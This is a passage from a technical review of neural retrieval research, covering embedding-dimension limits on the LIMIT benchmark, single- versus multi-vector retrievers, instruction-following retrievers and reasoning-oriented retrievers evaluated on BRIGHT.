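Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a test with 50,000 short profiles, each listing fewer than 50 things a person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries has the form "Who likes X?", and exactly two profiles mention X. The correct profiles all belong to the same 46 people, who form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

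The best single-vector retriever, the eight-billion-parameter Promptriever, had a recall@100 of only 19%, according to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GritLM reached 16% and Google's Gemini embedding model about 10%. The multi-vector retriever ModernColBERT reached 65%, and BM25 nearly 90%. Even when Weller and colleagues kept only the 46 relevant profiles, the best embedding model had a recall@2 below 60%.

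BM25 does well because the query and the correct profiles contain the same word. It also has a geometric advantage because it effectively uses a vector with one number for every word in the vocabulary. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the things people liked in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for the Qwen3 embedding model. BM25's success on LIMIT is therefore little help for reasoning tasks, where the useful passage often shares no keywords with the question.

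Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them in a single prompt with the 46 profiles. The task is easy for a model that processes queries and profiles together.

Dimension can't explain the failures on LIMIT's 46 profiles, so those failures don't demonstrate the theorem. Weller and colleagues fitted all the pairs into 12 dimensions by direct optimisation, while the embedding models they tested had 1,024 to 4,096.

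Another possible explanation is that long lists of unrelated likes are unlike anything in the retrievers' training data. Weller and colleagues reject this explanation because training on similar profiles, with different likes from those in the test, raised recall@10 only from near zero to 2.8%. But S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, raised recall@10 from about 1% to about 40% by training on one part of LIMIT and testing on the rest. Their gain may be larger because their retrievers had seen the test's likes in training.

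This training lowered the single-vector retriever's recall@100 on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, by more than 40%. A multi-vector retriever rose from 40% to 98% on LIMIT and lost only about 1% on MS MARCO.

### Few dimensions can be enough

S and colleagues also point out that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT in principle. If each query has at most k relevant passages, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, however large the collection is.

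In a standard construction, four numbers per passage are enough for a query to rank any chosen pair of passages first, however large the collection. Number the passages 1, 2, 3 and so on, and embed passage t as (t, t², t³, t⁴). Suppose a query needs passages 3 and 8. The expression −(t − 3)²(t − 8)² is zero for those two and negative for every other passage. It expands to 528t − 169t² + 22t³ − t⁴ − 576. The query vector (528, −169, 22, −1) therefore gives passages 3 and 8 an inner product of 576 and every other passage a lower one. Passage 4, for example, scores 560. The same method works for any other pair, and adding a fifth number, identical for every passage, makes it work for cosine similarity too. *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the number of dimensions has to grow with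 k but not with the size of the collection.

This doesn't contradict Weller and colleagues' theorem, because the construction doesn't provide a useful margin. For pairs from 100 passages, it guarantees a margin of only about 0.0000000004, according to a formula in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026). That is smaller than the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers often used to store embeddings. The correct passages would rank first in exact arithmetic, but a tiny error could change the order.

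Bangachev and colleagues therefore asked how many dimensions it takes to get the largest possible margin. Even with unlimited dimensions, the margin for all sets of k passages can't be much above 1/(2√k), which is about 0.35 for pairs. They prove that on the order of k log n dimensions are enough to get very close to this limit, and that at least on the order of k log(n/k) are necessary.

Bangachev and colleagues start their proof with ideal vectors in a space of any size and project them onto fewer dimensions. Preserving the score of every query for every passage would take on the order of k² log n dimensions, because there are so many possible queries. They instead preserve the lengths of certain weighted combinations of passage vectors. As long as none of these combinations becomes too short, a suitable query vector must exist, so they don't have to project the query vectors.

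The two theorems are consistent. For any fixed number of dimensions, a large enough collection contains sets that no query can retrieve with a given margin, but the number of dimensions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the collection's size. For sets of k = 10 passages, k ln(n/k) is about 115 when the collection has n = 1 million passages and 184 when it has 1 billion, so a collection a thousand times larger needs roughly 60% more dimensions. For pairs of passages and a margin of 0.1, the minimum that Weller and colleagues calculate rises only from 4 dimensions for 100 passages to 21 for 100 billion.

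Their minimum is higher for larger sets. With a million passages and the same margin of 0.1, it is 425 dimensions for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. But no number of dimensions allows that margin for all sets of 100, because the largest possible margin for them is about 0.05. The requirement is therefore too strict, and these figures are weak evidence about whether current embeddings have too few dimensions.

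The estimate based on direct optimisation depends on the loss. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which scores each pair of query and passage separately as relevant or irrelevant. This version needed close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of passages. With InfoNCE, the two gold passages compete with each other, so the loss can't reach zero even if both rank above every other passage. Most retrievers are trained with InfoNCE, so they may still have the problem, but it comes from the training method rather than from too few dimensions.

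Neither theorem settles how well a real retriever can do. "Of order k log n" leaves out a constant factor, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether 1,024 dimensions are enough for a particular collection. The proofs also don't require the vectors to be computable from text.

### What longer embeddings add in practice

If a lack of dimensions were holding current retrievers back, longer embeddings should help a lot. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained 13 networks with embeddings of between 32 and 28,672 numbers. They measured a loss much like InfoNCE, based on how well a network distinguishes a gold passage from 256 random ones. It closely follows the curve

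L(D) = A / D^α + δ

where D is the number of dimensions and A, α and δ are constants fitted for each network and test. However long the embeddings, the loss doesn't fall below δ.

For a network with 41 million parameters, tested on web search questions, the fitted loss falls from 1.28 with 32-dimensional vectors to 0.38 with 256 dimensions. Between 1,024 and 8,192 dimensions, it falls only from 0.347 to 0.341. At that stage, enlarging the network helps more than adding dimensions. A smaller network, with 29 million parameters and about 8,000 dimensions, did worse than the 41-million-parameter network with 256.

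On tasks unlike the training data, longer embeddings generally helped too, but less predictably. Killingback and colleagues tested two such tasks: finding the right statute for a legal question, which requires reasoning, and finding research papers from descriptions. Some networks got worse at finding papers as their embeddings grew, perhaps because they had learned to imitate a reranker too closely. A caveat to all these results is that random passages are easy to rule out, so the loss would barely reflect a shortage of dimensions that only affected the choice between very similar passages.

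S and colleagues describe another way dimension could matter, even when there is enough room for every set. In their simplified model of LIMIT, each item a person can like has a random vector, and a profile's embedding mixes the vectors of all its items, so each item is harder to detect in a longer list. For a list of ℓ items and d dimensions, the chance that a random irrelevant profile outscores a correct one shrinks roughly like e^(−d/ℓ) with one vector per profile, and like e^(−d/ln ℓ) with one vector per item. Each LIMIT profile lists 48 items, so ln ℓ is about 3.9 and, ignoring constant factors, the exponent is about 12 times larger in magnitude with separate vectors.

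A small chance of error per passage adds up over a large collection, so irrelevant passages can outrank the gold ones. When S and colleagues added a million MS MARCO passages to SciFact, a small test of scientific claims, a single-vector retriever's recall@10 fell by about 20%. Most of the added passages were on unrelated topics.

### The best query vector for a fixed collection

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares the two explanations most directly. Wikum and colleagues kept the passage vectors from existing networks unchanged. For each question, they used the gold labels to search for a query vector that ranks the gold passages above all others. This is a classic optimisation problem in which the query vector must have a positive inner product with each gold passage's vector minus each non-gold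 passage's vector.

The recall of these vectors is an estimate of the highest recall that any network that embeds questions could reach on the collection as it stands. The true limit may be higher, because the method could miss a better vector. Wikum and colleagues compared this estimate with the recall of real networks, before and after training them on part of each set's questions. They kept the passage vectors fixed throughout.

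The tests covered LIMIT, all 12 sets of BRIGHT and seven standard retrieval sets. The table shows some of the results for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model. Recall here is the share of a question's gold passages that the retriever finds when it returns as many passages as there are gold ones.

| Set | Ceiling | As released | Trained, on training questions | Trained, on new questions |
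|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 100% | 1.5% | 100% | 6.8% |
| BRIGHT: biology | 95.4% | 7.3% | 97.2% | 18.9% |
| BRIGHT: Stack Overflow | 91.0% | 3.4% | 90.0% | 10.3% |
| BRIGHT: Pony | 100% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 79.0% |
| BRIGHT: competition mathematics | 100% | 3.4% | 99.4% | 31.0% |
| BRIGHT: theorems | 100% | 18.9% | 100% | 30.4% |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 99.5% | 45.5% | 82.4% | 36.3% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 100% | 63.2% | 100% | 76.6% |

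The ceiling is above 95% for nearly all 20 sets, even with passage vectors from DistilBERT, a small older network. The clearest exception is a set of questions about COVID-19 research, where each question has nearly 500 gold passages. The Stack Overflow set also falls short, probably because many of its passages are copies of others. Two identical passages have identical vectors, so no query vector can rank the copy marked as gold above the other.

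Real networks rarely find half of the gold passages for questions they weren't trained on. On BRIGHT, the trained DistilBERT has an average recall of 0.957 on its training questions and 0.148 on new ones. For the Qwen3 model, the averages are 0.982 and 0.245. Much of the improvement from training comes from the Pony set. Its questions have about 20 gold passages each, all from one small programming manual, and the network may have learned which parts of the manual are often useful. Without Pony, training raises the Qwen3 model's average on new questions from about 0.11 to 0.20.

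The gap between training and new questions is partly due to a lack of data, as BRIGHT's sets supplied only 53 to 135 training questions each. If each set had its own training run, as seems likely, the network processed every question roughly 700 to 1,800 times and very likely memorised them. However, FiQA had 5,500 training questions, and training still lowered the Qwen3 model's recall on new ones from 45.5% to 36.3%, which suggests that the training method is also a problem. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up accounts for some of the gap and that better networks may exist.

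A high ceiling is also easier to reach than it sounds. If a question has one gold passage, using that passage's own vector as the query ranks it first, because its cosine similarity to itself is 1 and any vector pointing in a different direction scores lower. This works however badly the network has arranged the passages.

Even if the passage vectors were random, some query vector could usually rank several gold passages first. Suppose a question has 5 gold passages among 60,000, and every passage has a random 768-dimensional vector. A query vector pointing towards the average of the five would have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 to each, while the closest other passage would typically reach about 0.17. The ceiling would be close to 100%, but nobody could work out that query vector from the question's text. So the experiment makes a shortage of dimensions an unlikely cause of the low scores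 on BRIGHT. It doesn't show that the problem is only in how the network encodes questions, because part of it may be where the network put the passages.

### A rule that is easy to compute but hard to learn

Wikum and colleagues also prove that a network can fail to learn good query vectors even when a small network could compute them. In their artificial search task, each passage has a binary code, and the code of the best passage depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords.

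Suppose the first digit of a query's code is 1 if the query contains exactly one of "waterproof" and "insulated", and 0 if it contains both or neither. The second digit follows the same rule for "jacket" and "insulated", and the third for "waterproof" and "lightweight". The query "waterproof insulated jacket" has the code 001, while "lightweight waterproof jacket" has 110. The queries share two of their three words, but the correct passages for them have opposite codes. If the embedding replaces each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1, the queries' ideal vectors point in opposite directions.

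A small network with one hidden layer can follow such a rule perfectly. The hard part is learning which keywords affect which digit. Wikum and colleagues consider learners that receive only averages over the training data, each with a small error. Gradient descent on batches of examples behaves like this under certain conditions. Two different rules from their family give a random query the same code no more often than chance. The averages are therefore almost the same whichever rule is correct, and a learner can rule out only a few candidate rules with each one. The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of keywords, and so does the number of averages a learner needs to do better than guessing.

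The same task is easy for a learner that can examine examples one at a time. Each example gives a set of equations in arithmetic modulo 2, and about two examples per keyword are enough to solve them. The result is therefore about a way of learning. Wikum and colleagues also concede that the task is contrived and may not resemble real searches.

Reasoning tasks resemble the task of telling whether a count is odd or even, in that a small change to the input can change the right answer. For example, changing "x + y = 10" to "x − y = 10" can change which solved problem helps. But real wording also contains many clues that a network can learn gradually, whereas the odd-or-even task is designed to have none.

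### One vector or many

In tests on LIMIT by Wikum and colleagues, a trained multi-vector retriever found 99.8% of the correct profiles for new queries, compared with 6.8% for the Qwen3 model. Matching piece by piece suits a task where one item on a long list matters. Two theorems from 2026 concern whether single vectors could ever do as well.

*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) proves that single vectors of a similar size can't always reproduce multi-vector scores. If each passage has up to m vectors and the scores may be off by at most ε, some collections require single vectors with at least (ε²m)^(c/ε) dimensions, where c is a constant. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the exponent. An existing conversion method called MUVERA never needs more than m^(C/ε²) dimensions, where C is another constant, so the number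 of dimensions needed in the worst case is between these two bounds.

However, a retriever only has to rank passages correctly, which can be easier than reproducing their scores. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) show that single vectors of moderate size can rank every passage correctly in Jayaram's difficult example. They also construct a different example in which the ranking itself is hard.

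In their example, each query has several requirements, and a passage can meet each one in any of several ways. A shopper might want something in black or brown, in linen or cotton, and for the office or the beach. Suppose a query has eight requirements and a single-vector retriever adds up the matches. A product that matches two accepted options for each of seven requirements but none for the eighth gets 14 points. A product that meets all eight requirements once gets only 8, although it is the one the shopper wants.

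A multi-vector retriever can use one query vector per requirement. It scores a product by finding the best match for each query vector and adding up those match scores. Meeting a requirement in several ways adds no more to the score than meeting it in one way, and a product gets the maximum score only if it meets every requirement. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for m requirements, single vectors need a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with m, whereas the total size of the multi-vector representation grows only like m⁶. The theorem is about growth, not practical sizes. Even with two requirements, each vector in the construction has about 772 million numbers.

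Their benchmark, ANDOR, applies this idea to a search among 50,000 clothing products. Each query sets requirements for seven to nine categories, such as colour, material and season, and accepts several options in each. Exactly two products meet every requirement, and many others fail only one. Without special training, the multi-vector GTE-ModernColBERT had a recall@2 about 81% higher than the best single-vector model, from Cohere. After training on 800 queries, its recall@2 was about twice that of two similarly trained single-vector models.

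Jina Embeddings v4 provides the best comparison because the same network can produce either one vector or many. Agarwal and colleagues trained both outputs together, and the multi-vector output had 105% higher recall@2 and 62% higher recall@100. They consider this their strongest evidence that single vectors can represent less. But the outputs also differ in size, since the single vector has 2,048 numbers and the multi-vector output has 12,800 for a product description of 100 word pieces.

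Agarwal and colleagues also concede that five-dimensional vectors could rank products correctly for all of ANDOR's test queries, since each query has only two correct products. So the gap on these queries can't come from a lack of dimensions. More likely, matching piece by piece makes the rule easier to learn. A single vector might still have too few dimensions to handle every query shoppers could build from 20 categories.

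### Which limit affects reasoning tasks?

For the questions in BRIGHT, the main obstacle seems to be what retrievers learn. ReasonEmbed-4B and BGE-large both use one vector per text, but ReasonEmbed-4B is far better at finding theorems, so the single-vector format can't explain most of BGE-large's failures there. To embed the question about sprouting logs near the passage on the meristem, a network has to infer that the sprouts come from dividing cells before it compares the question with any passage, and lengthening the embedding doesn't provide that inference.

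Using several vectors per text doesn't do so either. It helps most when a query contains parts that a passage can match one by one, as in LIMIT and ANDOR. In Mary's cookie puzzle, no single word corresponds to the step it shares with the geometry problem, unless the network has already recognised the kind of problem. In the tests by Wikum and colleagues, the trained multi-vector retriever had an average recall of 0.18 on new BRIGHT questions, below the Qwen3 model's 0.245. The comparison is unfair to the multi-vector retriever, because it used a far smaller network and received only the first 32 word pieces of each question, while most BRIGHT questions are much longer.

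Geometry is more likely to matter when a task lets people combine conditions freely. Weller and colleagues give the example of QUEST, a benchmark with queries such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". Its 325,000 documents can form about 7 × 10⁹¹ different sets of 20, but it tests only 3,357 queries. A retriever could do well on all those queries and still be unable to return most of the other sets. But most of those sets are arbitrary, and nobody will ever ask for them. The theorem doesn't identify which sets a retriever can't return, and it doesn't cover retrievers that may make a few mistakes, so Weller and colleagues accept that single vectors might solve some reasoning tasks perfectly.

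## Can a retriever be trained to know what the task needs?

If retrievers do badly on BRIGHT mainly because of what they learn, different training should help. Researchers have tried training retrievers to respond to a description of the passage the task calls for. They have also tried training them on examples in which the link between question and passage has to be inferred.

### Telling the retriever what to look for

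Someone who searches for "implementing batch normalization in Python" may want an explanation, a piece of code or an earlier forum post with the same question. Task-aware retrieval specifies which, usually with an instruction in front of the query. The retriever encodes the instruction and query together, so the same query can get a different embedding for each task.

Su, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *One Embedder, Any Task*, trained a model called INSTRUCTOR on 330 datasets, each with its own instructions. The passages get an instruction too, so a new kind of task can require embedding the whole collection again. The training improved classification much more than retrieval. The 335-million-parameter INSTRUCTOR scored 73.9 on classification, up from 67.1 for the model it started from, but only 47.6 on retrieval, up from 47.4. A larger version rose from 48.0 to 49.3 on retrieval.

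*Task-aware Retrieval with Instructions* (Asai, Schick and colleagues, 2022) puts the instruction only on the query, so one set of passage embeddings serves every task. Most current models do the same. Instructions for the paper's model, TART, state how the passage should relate to the query, where it should come from, and whether it should be a sentence, a paragraph or something else. The paper also adds a new type of negative, a passage on the right topic but of the wrong kind. If the instruction asks for a reply in a conversation about armadillos, a Wikipedia paragraph about armadillos is a negative.

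On nine standard retrieval sets, the single-vector TART averaged 37.4, slightly less than the 38.0 of the Contriever model it started from. Instructions helped more when six tasks shared a collection of about 3.7 million documents, where passages of the wrong kind could compete with the right ones. Pooling the collections lowered Contriever's average from 63.9 to 54.6. TART lost less, 5.3 points going by its scores on the six tasks. (The paper prints a loss of 6.9, but its averages for this model don't match the individual scores.)

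### Testing whether the retriever obeys

A good score doesn't prove that a retriever used the instruction, since the query may have been enough. *FollowIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by changing the instruction and keeping the query. Its instructions came from news searches with detailed definitions of relevance, written for professional assessors. For example, the definition for a search about the Channel Tunnel's effect on British life and the economy excludes documents about the tunnel's cost and construction schedule. Annotators narrowed such definitions until about half of the relevant documents no longer qualified. A retriever that follows instructions should rank those documents lower than before.

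The score, p-MRR, compares each such document's old rank with its new one:

p-MRR = 1 − (old rank / new rank) if the document falls, and (new rank / old rank) − 1 if it rises

A document that falls from rank 2 to rank 10 gets 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. One that rises from 10 to 2 gets −0.8, and one that keeps its rank gets 0. Papers report the average multiplied by 100.

| Model | Training | p-MRR |
|---|---|---|
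| BM25 | None | −2.1 |
| TART (single-vector) | A few instructions per dataset | −5.0 |
| INSTRUCTOR-XL | Instructions for each dataset | −2.8 |
| GritLM-7B | Instructions for each dataset | 0.0 |
| RepLLaMA | No instructions | −3.1 |
| Promptriever | A separate instruction for each query | +11.2 |
| FollowIR-7B (reranker) | Definitions of relevance meant for assessors | +12.2 |

The early task-aware retrievers did no better than BM25. Weller and colleagues found that models treat an instruction as extra keywords. If the instruction excludes documents about construction, the word "construction" can bring the query closer to those documents. *mFollowIR* (2025), a multilingual version of their test, points out that a retriever can get a high nDCG by matching keywords without following the instruction.

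*Promptriever* (Weller, Van Durme and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single-vector retriever can do better. The researchers took about 490,000 queries from MS MARCO and had a language model write an instruction for each, such as a request to leave out films with more than one director. GPT-4o then wrote passages that answered the query but broke the instruction. These passages matter because if every passage that suits the query also suits the instruction, a network can ignore the instruction and still reach a low loss. In a test, a network trained without these passages did ignore the instructions.

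RepLLaMA and Promptriever share a base model and the original training data, so the 14.3-point difference between them comes from Promptriever's added training data. The added data did not hurt ordinary search. On standard retrieval sets without instructions, Promptriever averaged 55.0 and RepLLaMA 54.9.

### Instructions in 2026

Most embedding models now accept instructions but follow them weakly. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these models with 47 instructions. Some were for the right task, some were for other tasks, and one was random typing ("asdfjkl qpwoeiru zxcvbnm"). One of the tasks was to find the correct answer to a science question.

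Instructions that suited the task scored higher overall. But for seven of the eight models, most of the top-scoring instructions on the science questions were for something else, and the random typing was among the best for one of the strongest models. Whether an instruction suited the task explained about 10% or less of the variation in those seven models' scores. Scores were also higher for seven models when an instruction moved the query's embedding less, so a good instruction was mostly one that didn't make retrieval worse.

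Myntti and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from both training and testing. Benchmarks usually test each task on its own collection, where nearly every candidate is the right kind of text. They added a paraphrase of each question to the collection. A retriever looking for an answer should skip the paraphrase, even though no text is more similar to the question, but the models often retrieved it. Ordinary contrastive training does little to teach them to skip it, because the negatives are other passages and never rewordings of the query. Training with such paraphrases as negatives made the models much better at following instructions and had little effect on other tasks.

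So better negative examples in training could fix much of retrievers' failure to follow instructions. That would help a retriever return a solved problem instead of a definition, or a statute instead of a news story about it.

### What an instruction leaves undone

For Mary's cookie puzzle, a fitting instruction would be "find a solved problem that uses the same theorem". This states exactly what makes a passage relevant, but the retriever still has to infer that the puzzle calls for the pigeonhole principle and that the problem about points in a square uses it too. By contrast, the retriever can check a condition like "only one director" against something the passage states.

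BRIGHT's scores already reflect this limit, because researchers normally include instructions when they test instruction-trained models on it. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei et al., 2026) reports a score of 18.9 for INSTRUCTOR-XL, about four points above BM25.

*Answer is All You Need* (Peng, Zhang et al., 2024) comes closer to making the network do the inference. It treats the instruction as a question about the text and embeds the expected answer. With the instruction "Which theorem solves this?", the cookie puzzle and the geometry problem would get similar embeddings if the network answered "the pigeonhole principle" to both. To use this method for search, though, the network would have to answer the question for every passage in advance, and repeat the process for every new instruction.

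### ReasonIR, step by step

ReasonIR-8B was the first single-vector retriever built for reasoning tasks in general. Shao and colleagues began by comparing training queries with the queries they wanted the retriever to handle. Queries average 20 word pieces in Natural Questions and 21 in MS MARCO, but 194 in BRIGHT. Training on short queries does little to teach a network to pick out the important part of a long description, which is a separate problem from inference.

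They therefore had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write two kinds of training examples. The first kind, with about 245,000 examples, pairs a long query of 300 to 2,000 words with a passage that helps to answer it.

The second kind consists of about 100,000 hard queries written from real documents. Shao and colleagues selected documents with educational content and gave them to a model one at a time, because a model asked for difficult questions without a source document tends to produce easy and repetitive ones. Before writing a question, the model had to reason about the background knowledge, the usual ways of solving such problems, and realistic situations in which the document would help. The question had to make sense to someone who had never read the document, which served as the gold passage.

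Both kinds also need hard negatives. Researchers usually take them from the top results of an existing retriever, but that works badly here because existing retrievers are poor at these queries. Their mistakes are not very instructive, and some of their top results may be useful for answering the query. Shao and colleagues had the language model write the negatives too. When it wrote the query and the negative together, the negatives were short and easy to reject. They got better ones by asking for the negative in a separate turn, after giving the model the finished query and gold passage.

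They mixed all this with 1.4 million public examples and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the mixture. To see what each ingredient contributed, they also trained versions on parts of it. All scores are for BRIGHT's original queries.

| Training data | All 12 sets | TheoremQA, similar questions | TheoremQA, theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public only | 19.6 | 21.4 | 15.2 |
| Public and hard queries | 20.9 | 33.7 | 24.4 |
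| Public and long queries | 23.2 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| Public, long and easy queries | 22.3 | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| Public, long and hard queries | 24.4 | 31.9 | 27.2 |

Long queries account for most of the average gain. Ordinary retrievers may therefore struggle with BRIGHT in good part because they can't handle long questions. The hard queries matter most on the theorem sets, where on their own they raised the score for finding similar questions from 21.4 to 33.7.

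### How much of the gain is real?

The hard queries were based on documents from BRIGHT's own collection. The training data didn't include the test questions, but it did include many of the collection's passages, some of which are gold passages in the test. A retriever trained to match difficult questions to these passages has an advantage on BRIGHT that it wouldn't have on another collection.

The table limits how large this advantage can be. Easy queries written from the same documents did not help, so exposure to the text alone isn't enough. The version without any of these documents already scored 23.2, so this advantage can account for at most 1.2 points of the average and at most 7.5 points on the TheoremQA questions. Writing hard queries from an unrelated collection would have settled the matter, but Shao and colleagues didn't test this.

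A second reason for doubt, and one harder to dismiss, is that ReasonIR's lead over BM25 nearly disappeared when Zhao and colleagues had experts re-check and extend the gold passages for BRIGHT's seven forum sets. ReasonIR had led by 24.8 to 17.0 on the original versions of those sets, but by only 41.0 to 40.3 on the new ones. Zhao and colleagues blame its training data, which pair each query with a single gold passage, whereas a retriever scores higher on their measure by covering several aspects of a question. This can't be the whole explanation, because by their own account DIVER's training data also have one gold passage per query, and DIVER kept a large lead.

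### What the successors changed

Later retrievers also use synthetic questions and contrastive training, but differ in how they obtain the passages. The descriptions of RaDeR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed below follow Wei and colleagues.

| Retriever | Base model | Main change in the training data | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonIR-8B | Llama 3.1 | Long queries, and hard queries written from documents | 24.4 |
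| RaDeR-7B | GTE-Qwen2 | Varied hard negatives from a search over solution steps | 25.5 |
| RTriever-4B | Qwen3 | Several complementary gold passages per question | 27.7 |
| DIVER-Retriever-4B | Qwen3 | Repeated mining of negatives, guided by written rationales | 28.9 |
| ReasonEmbed-4B | Qwen3 | Candidate passages filtered, then labelled by a language model | 37.1 |

BGE-Reasoner, an eight-billion-parameter model also built on Qwen3, scores 33.8.

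The table can't show whether RaDeR's data are better than ReasonIR's, because the base models differ. The last three rows are easier to compare, since all three retrievers start from four-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. ReasonEmbed's lead of more than eight points over DIVER presumably comes mostly from its data and training, and labelling is one plausible reason. In ReasonIR's training data, the gold passage for a hard question is the document the question was generated from, although Shao and colleagues acknowledge that another document may be more relevant. ReasonEmbed's developers instead have a language model judge the candidate passages. Better labels would matter a lot in this kind of retrieval, because a passage that looks irrelevant may be what the solver needs.

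RTriever is meant to find passages for every part of a question. Difficult questions often have several parts, and a retriever trained on one gold passage per question may return ten passages about the same part. Zhao and colleagues took 140,000 short queries from MS MARCO and had a language model rewrite each one as a longer post by an imagined person with some background. The model then wrote a full answer to each analytical question, split the answer's reasoning into two or three non-overlapping parts, and wrote one gold passage for each part. For every gold passage, it also wrote a negative on the same topic that leaves out a needed part.

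Training does not make full use of this design. At each step, the network gets one randomly chosen gold passage and one negative. It learns that each gold passage belongs near the question, but the loss does not reward a varied set of results over ten passages on one part. Zhao and colleagues call this use of their data intentionally simple and leave objectives with several gold passages to future work.

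RTriever's training questions come from ordinary web searches and its passages from a language model, with no documents from BRIGHT. Its score of 27.7 on BRIGHT therefore suggests that some of what a retriever learns from such training carries over to questions and documents from elsewhere.

### Reasoning before embedding

All the retrievers in the table embed the query in one pass through the network, which leaves little room for multi-step inference. Some newer models write out their reasoning, then embed it together with the question. They still embed each passage in advance in a single pass, so building the index takes no more compute than before.

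O1 Embedder, by Yan, Liu and Lian, is an early example. As Wei and colleagues describe it, a strong language model proposes several "thoughts" for each training question, and the developers use a committee of retrievers to select the useful ones. The network then learns simultaneously to write such thoughts and to embed the question near its gold passage.

T1-4B, which scores 37.1 on BRIGHT, goes further. Wang and colleagues trained it in three stages. In the first, it learned basic retrieval from 400,000 MS MARCO examples. In the second, it learned to write a short text before each embedding, using the 82,000 examples published with ReasonEmbed. In the third, it wrote several texts for the same question, and reinforcement learning strengthened the ones that led to better rankings. The reward starts from a smoothed version of the gold passage's rank:

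Rank(p) = 1 + Σ σ( (s(q, n) − s(q, p)) / τ )

Here s is the similarity score, the sum runs over the negatives n, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A negative that scores far above the gold passage p adds about 1 to the rank, and one that scores far below adds almost nothing. For a question with one gold passage, the reward is 1 − log Rank(p) / log(N + 1), where N is the number of negatives. If one of seven negatives scores far above the gold passage and the other six score far below it, the rank is about 2 and the reward is about 1 − log 2 / log 8 = 0.67. Because the rank is smooth, a text that only narrows the gap still gets a slightly higher reward.

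The average score on BRIGHT was 23.0 after the first stage, 35.7 after the second and 37.1 after the third. The third stage, reinforcement learning, added only 1.4 points to the average and lowered the score on the Pony programming set from 36.6 to 31.9.

Wang and colleagues argue that contrastive training gives the network a fixed notion of relevance, whereas T1 can work out a new link for each question. As evidence, they report that the same base model reached only 33.2 with ordinary contrastive training. But ReasonEmbed-4B also averages 37.1, and it uses contrastive training, a base model of the same size and no written reasoning. Most of T1's strength may therefore come from the data the two models share.

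T1 also learns to write a passage like the one it needs and search for similar text, which is not quite reasoning in the usual sense. The example texts for its second training stage came from a language model instructed to write the ideal document itself, in about 100 to 200 words, rather than explain what it should contain. The instructions also describe suitable styles for robotics code, banking regulation, oceanography and aquaponics. This list closely resembles BRIGHT's subjects, so some of the gain may come from fitting the benchmark.

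Writing takes time because the model has to produce word pieces one after another, whereas it can process the pieces of a finished text all at once. A text of 150 words is roughly 200 word pieces. By Shao and colleagues' rule of two operations per parameter for each piece, a four-billion-parameter model needs about 1.6 trillion operations to write it, not far from the 1.1 trillion that Wei and colleagues estimate for embedding an average text. Wang and colleagues describe the overhead as small but report no search times.

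### Keeping the reasoning inside the vectors

Latent reasoning tries to avoid this delay by changing the embedding directly, without writing anything. Wei and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues, the Dense Reasoner, that shows the idea in its simplest form. Let e be the embedding of a question, and e* the embedding of the same question after a language model has added its reasoning. A small network M learns to turn the first into the second by minimising the average of

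‖M(e) − e*‖²

over many questions. When a user searches, only the small network runs, which takes very little time. LaSER, by Jin and colleagues, builds a similar shortcut into the retriever itself, so that it acquires reasoning patterns in training and applies them as vectors.

M's only input is the original embedding. If "x + y = 10" and "x − y = 10" produce nearly the same e, M will produce nearly the same output for both, even if the written reasoning would have led to different theorems. The method can learn regular shifts, such as from a description of symptoms towards the likely disease, but it is less suited to questions where a small detail changes the answer. A model that writes its reasoning can go back to the wording of the question at every step.

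### Do the gains carry over?

The evidence on ordinary search is better for instruction training than for reasoning training. Promptriever lost no performance on standard test sets, and the models that Myntti and colleagues retrained lost little. Wei and colleagues conclude that retrievers built for reasoning still often do worse than strong general-purpose embedding models, even though several have been shown to work on more than one benchmark. Shao and colleagues report results for ReasonIR only on BRIGHT and two exams, and Wang and colleagues tested T1 only on BRIGHT.

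The lead over general-purpose models on BRIGHT itself is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report 23.7 for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model, whereas *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* reports 14.0. The two papers may have used different instructions or cut off the texts at different lengths. If the higher figure is right, ReasonIR is less than one point ahead of a general-purpose model of the same size, though ReasonEmbed is still more than 13 points ahead.

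ReasonEmbed's advantage does not always carry over to new domains. It loses its lead over DIVER in medicine, and it trails general-purpose models in the paper search that Kim and colleagues designed. Two retrievers trained on scientific documents, SPECTER2 and OpenScholar, also trailed the general-purpose models. The share of helpful papers they found was at least 16 percentage points lower for central research questions and at least 27 points lower for narrower ones. Their training taught them which papers are related, but related papers often don't help with the research question.

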